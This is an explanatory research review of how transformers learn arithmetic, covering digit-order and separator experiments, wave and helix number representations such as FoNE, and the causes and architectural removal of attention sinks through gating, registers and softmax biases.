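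Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, measured the effect of easy examples more directly. Their task differed slightly from the later one. The numbers had five digits and could begin with zeros, and only the answer was in reverse order. They started from a one-layer model and tried three changes suggested by their analysis: reversing the answer to make carries easier, adding layers to hold intermediate results, and including more easy problems. In an easy problem, all but one digit of the multiplier were fixed at zero.

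| Changes to the one-layer model | Five-digit products correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answer | 0.0% |
| More easy problems | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answer | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

The row with more layers and a reversed answer is the closest to the 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues, and its accuracy was also low. Adding easy problems to that combination raised accuracy from 8.7% to 99.9% without a running-sum loss. A deep enough model can apparently learn the missing steps if the training data lets it start with simple cases. This fits the broad diagnosis that the obstacle lies in training, but it means the success of the running-sum loss doesn't show which account of the obstacle is right.

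In July 2026, a team with several of the same members compared such changes with the methods people use. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that written working alone raised a one-layer model's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 80.2%, and that adding a reversed answer raised it to 99.6%. It reports 79.1% for extra layers alone and 99.9% when they were combined with a reversed answer. These last two figures are identical to the 12-layer results in the 2024 paper, which elsewhere gives only 1.6% for extra layers alone. Easy problems, which the 2026 paper doesn't mention, may have contributed to its figures, so it is hard to tell how much extra layers achieve by themselves.

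Its results on division are more informative. Long division starts with the highest digit, so if reversal helps multiplication by matching the order of calculation, it should hurt division. In the deeper models, reversing the answer raised multiplication accuracy from 79.1% to 99.9% and lowered division accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%. If reversal were simply a better format, accuracy on division should not have fallen. Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners, but the arithmetic determines the order of calculation for people and models alike. Reversal doesn't always help, either. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to add four numbers, those that wrote the answer in normal order learned faster overall.

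In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply numbers of up to four digits, without reversal or an added loss. They put a space between adjacent digits. The best model got 89% of the products right, and two more runs reached 80% and 78%. A single run without spaces reached 1%. The spaces may help because the model can work out the next digit at a space without also representing the current digit there. They also give the model more positions to compute in, and Satariyan and colleagues have not yet separated the two effects.

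They did, however, run the kind of causal test that is missing from the study by Bai and colleagues. They paired problems in which the products in column 3 had the same or nearly the same total, but the carry was 10 in one problem and 5 in the other. They then copied the activations at the space before that column's answer digit from the second problem into the first. If the products add up to 47, for instance, the digit should change from 7 (47 + 10 = 57) to 2 (47 + 5 = 52). When they copied the activations after the fifth layer, the digit changed as predicted in 84% of cases.

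The patch shows that the model uses what it stores at that space, but the stored quantity could be either the carry or the running sum. In these pairs, the two always differ by about the same amount. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with different column totals would tell them apart. If the space holds the running sum, then a model that was never shown intermediate steps will have learned on its own the quantity that Bai and colleagues had to build into the loss.

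## Number embeddings modelled on the waves found inside language models

In the multiplication study, Bai and colleagues found that their model represented digits as combinations of waves, but the loss they added did not test this. Other researchers had already found similar waves in language models trained on ordinary text. In 2025 a team at the University of Southern California used such waves in a new method of encoding numbers for a transformer, which then learned addition from far fewer examples. The method could work whether or not language models use the waves to add.

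### Adding numbers by adding angles

A dial with ten marks can store the last digit of a number as an angle. The marks are 36° apart, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The mark at 180° is 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. Adding angles on this dial is addition modulo 10, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 10.

A network can store the point on the dial as two coordinates. For a number x and a circle with period T, they are

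φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

The coordinates of a sum follow from those of the numbers being added. If their angles are α and β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 7 and 8, the points are (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.31, −0.95), and the formulas give (−1, 0), the point at 180°. The network must be able to multiply coordinates, but it doesn't have to memorize any sums.

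A circle with period 10 puts 5 and 15 at the same point. A circle with period 100 separates them, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 15 into 14 or 16. With both circles, a network can get a number's approximate size from the period-100 circle and its exact last digit from the period-10 circle.

### Circles in small and large transformers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition. The networks placed each input on several circles with different periods and combined the angles using trigonometric identities. The researchers confirmed this by examining the weights and ablating individual waves. But circles suit this task unusually well because sums in modular arithmetic wrap around. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm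 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even on this task, different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) also found waves in a model doing ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model already trained on general text, to add two numbers of up to 260, and it got 99.74% of test problems right. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to each layer's effect on the logits of the possible answers. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. When the problem was 15 + 93, for example, one MLP layer gave more weight to all even numbers, and most MLP layers gave more weight to numbers near the answer, 108.

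The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers removed long or short waves from the outputs of its layers. Short waves were those with periods up to about 10, including 10 itself.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without short waves in attention, the model's answers were off by less than 6. Any mechanism might produce such near misses, because removing short waves blurs any sharp peak in the logits. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. These errors are stronger evidence for the wave explanation, because numbers that far apart fall at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

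Zhou and colleagues also ran an engineering test. GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch on the same task, reached 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it token embeddings from a pretrained model and kept these fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings helped, but the waves may not be the reason, because the embeddings also contain whatever else the earlier model had learned about numbers, including their size. A sharper test would remove the waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 from the embeddings before training, and compare the result with that of removing equally strong waves of other periods.

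Finding such waves in a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the model uses them to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in LSTMs, an older kind of network. It also finds them in how often each number appears in the training text, possibly because writers prefer round numbers. The paper proves that a strong wave with period 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. The strength of a wave depends on averages over many numbers, and individual embeddings may vary too much for a classifier to place each number correctly.

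### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether three models with six to eight billion parameters each (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) use the circles when adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number's activation as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

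They then ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix point for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 86% as much as patching in the real activation did. A fit with the same number of directions, chosen only to capture as much variation as possible, achieved 73%, and a polynomial achieved 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the variation-based fit on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so these models may store more about a number than the helix captures.

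In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from the work on modular addition. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities to build the new helix, but they could not isolate that step. They also note that the model might combine the Clock with other methods.

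### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and argued that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the right answer, 158, ends up with the highest logit because many neurons each raise it slightly.

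In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep most of its arithmetic performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. They counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 0.6 with those the heuristic predicted, so a matched neuron may also respond to many problems its heuristic doesn't predict.

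The two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different terms. Consider an invented neuron that computes

max(0, cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10) − 0.9)

The cosine is 1 when a + b ends in 8 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron fires only for answers that end in 8. Researchers could call this either a heuristic or reading a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted sums of waves to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values kept about 75% of the performance.

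Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from a and b to a + b. It might rotate one number by the other, following a rule that works for any pair, or it might combine many narrower rules. The evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for the answer is consistent with both possibilities. Nikankin and colleagues accept Fourier features as part of the mechanism, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. No experiment described here distinguishes between them.

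### How FoNE encodes a number

The four researchers behind the 2024 study of GPT-2 XL, joined by a fifth, went on to design a number code based on such circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, short for Fourier Number Embedding, put every number into a single token instead of splitting it into digits or groups of digits. Each digit gets one circle, and so two coordinates. For 347, the circles have periods 10, 100 and 1,000:

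| Period | Remainder of 347 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 252° |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° |
| 1,000 | 347 | 124.9° |

Zeros fill the rest of the vector, and the model adds it to the embedding of a special number token. Decimals work the same way, with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on.

The design only partly copies what the researchers had found. On the project's web page, Zhou and colleagues explain that 1 and 11 fall at the same point on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they added circles with longer periods. They also left out periods 2 and 5, since including them made almost no difference to accuracy.

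To produce an answer, the model outputs two coordinates for each digit. A decoder compares them with ten points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the best match. The model therefore has to separate the digits as well as add the angles. For 300 + 47, adding the angles with period 100 gives 169.2°, which is closer to the point for 5 (180°) than to the point for the correct tens digit, 4 (144°). *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) likewise points out that FoNE isn't meant to make arithmetic work directly on the embeddings.

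### Gains in accuracy, data and tokens

Zhou and colleagues used the Llama 3.2 1B architecture to train transformers of several sizes from scratch on addition, subtraction and multiplication. They compared FoNE with three other ways of representing numbers: one token per digit, Llama's usual tokens of up to three digits, and xVal, which multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value.

| Number format | Six-digit decimal addition | Five-digit subtraction | Multiplication |
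|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama's tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

On decimal addition, FoNE needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the usual formats needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. FoNE used one token for the longest number, while Llama's tokenizer used three and single-digit tokenization used seven. A pass through the training data took 3 minutes 18 seconds with FoNE and almost 12 minutes with single digits. A FoNE model with 38 million parameters also beat a fine-tuned, pretrained Llama 3.2 1B on all three operations. The perfect multiplication score emphasized in FoNE's abstract was for three-digit numbers.

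The most informative comparison for the role of the circles is with a simpler code, in which Zhou and colleagues stored each digit as a single value, so 567 became [5, 6, 7], still in one token. On decimal addition, the simpler code reached 99.3% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after six. The circles clearly helped, but the model could reach most of the accuracy without them.

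Zhou and colleagues explain the rest by how transformers rescale their activations, not by how language models add. Rescaling makes [9, 9, 9] and [8, 8, 8] almost identical, but it preserves the difference between two angles on a circle, because every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. Ten unrelated vectors of equal length, one for each digit, would have the same advantage. If a model using those vectors learned as quickly as one using FoNE, the circular arrangement would not be the reason for FoNE's speed.

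### Longer numbers and a binary alternative

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) independently tested FoNE in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They trained small language models on text and several numerical tasks together, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

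Kreitner and colleagues had predicted this from the mathematics. When numbers are encoded as positions on circles, each part of a sum's code depends only on the matching parts of the two numbers' codes. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so a network has to recover the digits, multiply them, carry, and encode the result again. They also tried encoding logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition of angles, but this made ordinary addition hard. Their attempts to combine the two codes failed.

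Their own design, BitTokens, stores a number as the 64 bits that computers use for decimals, along with the bits of its reciprocal to help with division. It was nearly perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. The design didn't depend on finding binary numbers inside a language model, and its success is no reason to expect them there.

Later designs keep circles where they suit the task. *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, by Hwang, Bae and Lee, uses circles with prime periods for modular arithmetic. An encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) keeps periods that are powers of ten, but adds separate features for a number's size and sign.

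### Turning the circles inside a language model

FoNE's success is weak evidence about how GPT-J adds, because FoNE would probably have worked however GPT-J does it. The angle formulas are true regardless of how language models work, and the FoNE models were trained from scratch with a number code their designers supplied. Someone with no interest in language models' internals might also have tried FoNE, since Fourier features had already improved networks that take coordinates as input.

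A better test would change the circles in a model that nobody designed to have them. Suppose GPT-J is working on 23 + 45. A researcher could turn the stored 23 forward by one step on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, leaving the line and the circle with period 100 unchanged. If the model uses the short circles to find the last digit, it should answer 69 instead of 68. If the waves are only a by-product of how often numbers occur in text, the change should affect the answer no more than an equally large change in random directions. Neither result would affect how well FoNE works.

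The same turn on 29 would produce a combination that no number has, with a last digit of 0 but a size of about 29. For 29 + 45, the model should answer 75 instead of 74. This is a stricter test than patching in the helix point of another number, because the model cannot treat the altered activation as a number it has already seen.

A model could pass both tests by using heuristics based on the circles. To distinguish these from a general rotation, a researcher could turn both numbers forward by half a step, which is 18° on the circle with period 10. Neither new position corresponds to a digit, but if the model adds the angles, the last digit of its answer should rise by one. Rules learned separately for each digit might not give that result. The wave with period 2 has only two values on whole numbers, so the researcher would have to remove it first and check that the model can still add.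 A failure would be hard to interpret, because the altered activations might disrupt some other part of the model.

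## Attention sinks and the architectures built to remove them

A success like FoNE's is easier to interpret when the explanation also predicts that some odd behaviour will disappear. One such behaviour is the attention sink, where a token receives much of a model's attention although it carries almost no information. In language models, this is usually the first token of the text. The leading explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight on some token. If this is right, a model that lets its heads retrieve nothing should not form sinks. Several teams have built such models since 2023.

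### Attention with nothing to fetch

Attention sinks are common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. In other kinds of transformer, the sinks may be punctuation marks, separator tokens or patches of plain background in an image.

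An attention head turns its logits into weights with the softmax, the same formula that turns a model's final logits into probabilities. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens and none matches its query, so each has a logit of 0. Each token still gets a weight of 0.25, and the head writes the average of their values into the residual stream.

If we add a sink with a logit of 5, it gets 148/152 of the weight, since e⁵ is about 148, and the four tokens together get about 0.03. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. The head can still respond to a matching token. If one of the four logits rises to 8, that token gets 95% of the weight.

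In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found this pattern in BERT, an older language model. Some heads put nearly all their weight on separators, full stops and commas, and these tokens had small values. The Qualcomm researchers wanted to explain why transformers produce a few extremely large activations, or outliers, which make it hard to store activations as 8-bit numbers. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from 0 to 735, neighbouring levels are 2.9 apart, and every activation below 1.4 is rounded to 0.

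Their explanation connects the outliers to the sinks in four steps:

1. To write nothing, a head has to put nearly all its weight on tokens with small values.
2. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the logits of those tokens must be far above the rest.
3. The model rescales activations between layers, which shrinks large numbers. An earlier MLP layer therefore has to write an enormous number to produce a big enough gap.
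4. The unwanted weights never quite reach zero, so training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

### Letting a head write nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues derived two changes from this account. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

new weight = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax weight + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, clipping sets every attention weight below about 2.9% to exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each of them about 0.8%, so clipping reduces its output to zero and no sink is necessary.

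The second change, gated attention, multiplies the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small learned function computes from the current token's activations. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing at that position, whichever tokens it attends to.

If the account is right, both changes should shrink the outliers and make 8-bit storage work. Bondarenko and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, and a vision transformer. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for the language models and accuracy for the vision transformer.

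| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 359 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| Vision transformer | Clipped | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
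| Vision transformer | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

The tests on BERT also checked whether any small disturbance of the softmax would suppress outliers. Clipping only at the top, which produces exact ones instead of exact zeros, left the largest activation at 741, while clipping only at the bottom reduced it to 20. The account can also explain why a weaker clip at the bottom, with γ = −0.003, had little effect. That clip's cutoff of 0.3% is below the 0.8% that each of 128 tokens gets when attention is even, so a head still could not reduce its output to zero by spreading its attention.

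Clipped softmax made OPT's 8-bit perplexity worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. One possible explanation is that OPT processes text from left to right, so its heads can attend to only a few tokens at the start of a text but hundreds later on, and no single cutoff suits both. Gating doesn't depend on the number of tokens, and it worked on all three models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, it lowered 8-bit perplexity from about 990 to 30, still far above the 12.2 at full precision.

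### Keeping the first tokens in memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon while working on a different problem. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation this memory fills up, and the obvious remedy is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When the researchers kept only those of the last 1,024 tokens in Llama 2 13B, its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158.

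They attributed the collapse to the loss of the sinks. In the four-token example, deleting the sink raises the other tokens' weights from 0.7% to 25% each, so a head that contributed almost nothing now contributes almost forty times as much. Keeping the sinks should therefore prevent the collapse. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020 kept in memory, perplexity was 5.40. The method, StreamingLLM, remained stable on texts of 4 million tokens.

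The first tokens might instead have mattered for their meaning, so Xiao and colleagues replaced all four with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens. The model evidently depends on those positions rather than on the words in them. But StreamingLLM's success doesn't show why, because we would expect the same result under any explanation in which the first positions hold something the model can't do without.

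A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. Ordinary models often needed several of the first tokens, and Xiao and colleagues suspected that this was because their training texts had no consistent opening token. They predicted that a model trained with the same learnable token at the start of every text would need only that one. They also tried a formula that Evan Miller had proposed in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

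weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(xⱼ))

The extra 1 in the softmax denominator acts like a token with a logit of 0 and a value of zero, so a head can bring its output close to zero by making all its other logits strongly negative. The researchers trained three models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity with different numbers of initial tokens kept in memory.

| Training | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
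|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token worked as predicted, but the result with the extra 1 is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The extra 1 removes the requirement that the weights on real tokens add up to 1, but the model still relied on its first tokens and did far worse without them than the ordinary model did. The result comes from one small model and one test text, but it suggests that sinks may do more than absorb unused weight.

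### Writing nothing or writing a constant

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed another possible function for the kind of outlier that Bondarenko and colleagues studied. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a short example were massive. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive ones appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and hardly changed from one text to another.

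Setting these four activations to zero in one early layer raised the model's perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations being present, but they carry no information about the text. They are like the head with a constant output, which only zero ablation damages.

Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, and that the values of those tokens then add a roughly constant vector to the head's output. On this account, a sink supplies a bias, a fixed quantity that the layer adds whatever the input. To test it, they gave each head an extra learned key and value, k′ and v′, that belong to no token:

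output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + w′v′

Here w′ is the query's attention weight on k′. Models trained with this addition no longer developed massive activations, as the bias account predicts. The sum-to-one account also predicts this, because a head could learn a v′ of zero and use the extra key as a sink. The two accounts make different predictions for an extra key without a value, which lets a head write nothing but doesn't supply a constant.

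OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models contain almost exactly this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax, which allows the head to attend to no token at all. If s is the bias, the formula is

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (exp(s) + the sum of exp(xⱼ))

Miller's version is the case s = 0. With s = 5, the four tokens in the earlier example again share about 0.03 of the weight. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the sink's share and doesn't rescale the other weights, so the head's output shrinks.

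The model card doesn't compare versions with and without the bias, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined the 20-billion-parameter model and found massive activations and attention sinks at the first token. The sinks rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens and so can't reach the first one. The paper hypothesizes that the model still uses the first token to supply a constant because the learned bias has no value vector. The remaining sinks count against the simplest form of the sum-to-one account, but measuring how much the bias reduced them would require a comparison model. Training one model with the bias alone and another with a value vector added would test the hypothesis.

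### Registers in vision models

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of image patches in DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches mostly show plain background and appear as bright spots in attention maps.

A probe could recover a patch's position 42% of the time from an ordinary patch but only 23% from an outlier. Outlier patches were much better for identifying the type of aircraft in the whole image, with 79% accuracy against 17% for ordinary patches. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model discards the contents of redundant patches and reuses those patches to store information about the whole image. This explanation differs from the sum-to-one account because the token is used for storage.

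They predicted that the outliers would disappear from the image patches if the model could store this information elsewhere. They added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. In all three kinds of model they retrained, the outliers disappeared from the patches. In DINOv2, one register was enough. The probe for aircraft types scored 71% on the register, close to the 73% it had scored on outlier patches in a comparable model without registers.

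The cleaner patches helped with tasks that depend on local detail. On one benchmark for finding objects without labels, DINOv2 improved from 35.3% to 55.4%. Another model, OpenCLIP, fell slightly from 38.8% to 37.1%, although its outliers had also disappeared. Darcet and colleagues found that the OpenCLIP vectors used for this task had no outliers even without registers, so there were none for registers to remove.

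More than one theory therefore correctly predicts that adding registers removes the outliers. A register could store information about the image, supply a constant or absorb unused attention. Sun and colleagues favour the constant because they found that register values don't depend on the image. The probe's 71% result seems to contradict this, but a probe can read small variations around a large constant. The disappearance of the outliers cannot show whether the rest of the network uses those variations.

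*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the long vectors in a trained network and edits their activations to imitate registers, without retraining. Unlike adding registers during training, this edit tests a claim about which neurons produce those vectors.

### The gate that removed the sink

The largest of these experiments came from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates at different points in the attention layer of a model with 15 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2.5 billion for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The best gate acted on each head's output, after the weighted average of the values:

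gated output = output ⊙ σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The table shows how much attention the first token received, the largest activation averaged over layers, and perplexity.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
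| On the output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the most useful control for the sum-to-one account. Its gate has the same position and number of parameters as the best one, but it cannot close, so a head cannot use it to shut off its output. The sink remained almost as strong as in the ordinary model. In the version that removed the sink, the gates were closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. A gate that ignores the input, and so cannot shut off a head's output specifically when there is nothing to fetch, also left most of the sink in place.

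The gate on the values tests a rival claim, that sinks exist because massive activations attract attention. This gate reduced the largest activation by 88%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. The sink weakened, though, so massive activations may still contribute to it. The gate on the output reduced the largest activation to 94, close to the 125 left by the gate on the values, but the first token received only a sixth as much attention, so something other than the size of the activations must account for that difference.

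The sum-to-one account can explain this. A gate on the values depends on the earlier token that a head is reading, not on the current token. It can empty the first token's value, but when the head has nothing to fetch, its attention weight still has to go to some such empty token. A gate on the output depends on the current token, so it can shut off the head's output directly, without the weight having to go to an empty token.

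Qiu and colleagues used the same approach to show that large activations in the residual stream can't be the only cause of unstable training. Gated models trained reliably at learning rates that made ordinary models fail, and their smaller activations seemed a likely reason. But when the researchers trained ordinary models while limiting what each layer could add to the residual stream, first to between −300 and 300 and then to between −100 and 100, training still failed at the high learning rate.

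Alibaba has since used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, and the Chinese company Moonshot included it in Kimi K3, a 2026 model.

### A design found by search

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, which raises the question of how far the winner's success supports any explanation. One concern is that the winner was lucky, but this is unlikely because the same gate also lowered perplexity in 1.7-billion-parameter models of two depths, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

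A wide enough search can find a good design whatever the researchers believe about sinks. The success of a design found this way provides little support for an explanation of sinks, even if the result is replicated, because the design didn't follow from the explanation. Qiu and colleagues formed their hypothesis about sinks after they had seen which gates worked best.

The gate also improves models for reasons unrelated to sinks. In an ordinary head, there is only a weighted average between the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that writes the head's output, so together they can do no more than a single matrix of limited rank. Any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without any gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two thirds of the best gate's improvement. The gate that could not close achieved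 almost half of that improvement while leaving the sink in place.

The perplexity figures are therefore weak evidence about sinks. The fall in first-token attention is much better evidence, because the variants expected to keep the sink did keep it. Some of those variants came after the hypothesis, including the gate that cannot close, which Qiu and colleagues built to check whether closing mattered.

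Two years before the Qwen team's search, Bondarenko and colleagues had reasoned that heads that need to write nothing could use a gate on the attention output, and had predicted the gate's effect on outliers before training any models. Their models were much smaller, and they measured outliers instead of the share of attention on the first token. But because they derived the gate first, someone who rejected their account would have had less reason to expect the result. The Qwen team's experiment extends that result to a larger scale, even though the team chose its design by comparing alternatives.

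Removing the sink also helped models handle texts longer than those they were trained on, a benefit that perplexity doesn't capture. Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 by changing how they encode position. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, before the extension. At 128,000 tokens, after it, they scored 58.8 and 31.7. The sink apparently does little harm at the lengths a model has trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink adapts poorly when the position encoding changes, but they don't have a theory of why.

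### How GPT-2 makes its sink

The sum-to-one account explains why training might produce a sink, but not how a model makes every head favour the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked this out for GPT-2 Small. The model adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. The first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in three of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. The key matrices in later layers give these coordinates large weights. The resulting key aligns with a constant vector that each head adds to all its queries, so position 1 gets a high attention score from every token.

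They tested each part of this circuit by intervening while the model ran. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the constant from the queries | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 in the MLP's output | 3.5% |
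| Make the same swap with the unprocessed vectors | 55.7% |
| Blank out the first token's embedding | 56.1% |
| Disable the three coordinates in the key matrices | 36.7% |
| Disable three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The controls make the evidence for this circuit strong, but some of the sink remains when the researchers remove the query constant or the three coordinates, so other parts must contribute. Massive activations help produce the sink in GPT-2. This is compatible with the Qwen team's finding that a model can have a sink without them, because different models may build sinks differently.

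Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that other models form sinks even though they have no constant in their queries, no MLP layers or no position vectors. A designer who removed one of these parts from GPT-2 before training would probably find that the model still formed a sink by other means. The account of GPT-2's circuit could still be right, because the circuit would be one of several ways to meet the same need. If the sum-to-one account is right, a gate is more likely to work in other architectures because it removes the need for a sink.

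### An inconclusive test in small models

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, September 2026) tested the gate on models with about one million parameters. The models had to find a value hidden among filler symbols while also predicting each next symbol. Adding the gate lowered the average attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. But three ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the researchers called the comparison inconclusive.

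They also found that the average gate value after 1,500 training steps was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen team's model. The gates were mostly open, so the heads had not learned to close them and write nothing. The sum-to-one account predicts that a sink will disappear when heads are able to write nothing and learn to do so, and these models did not meet the second condition.

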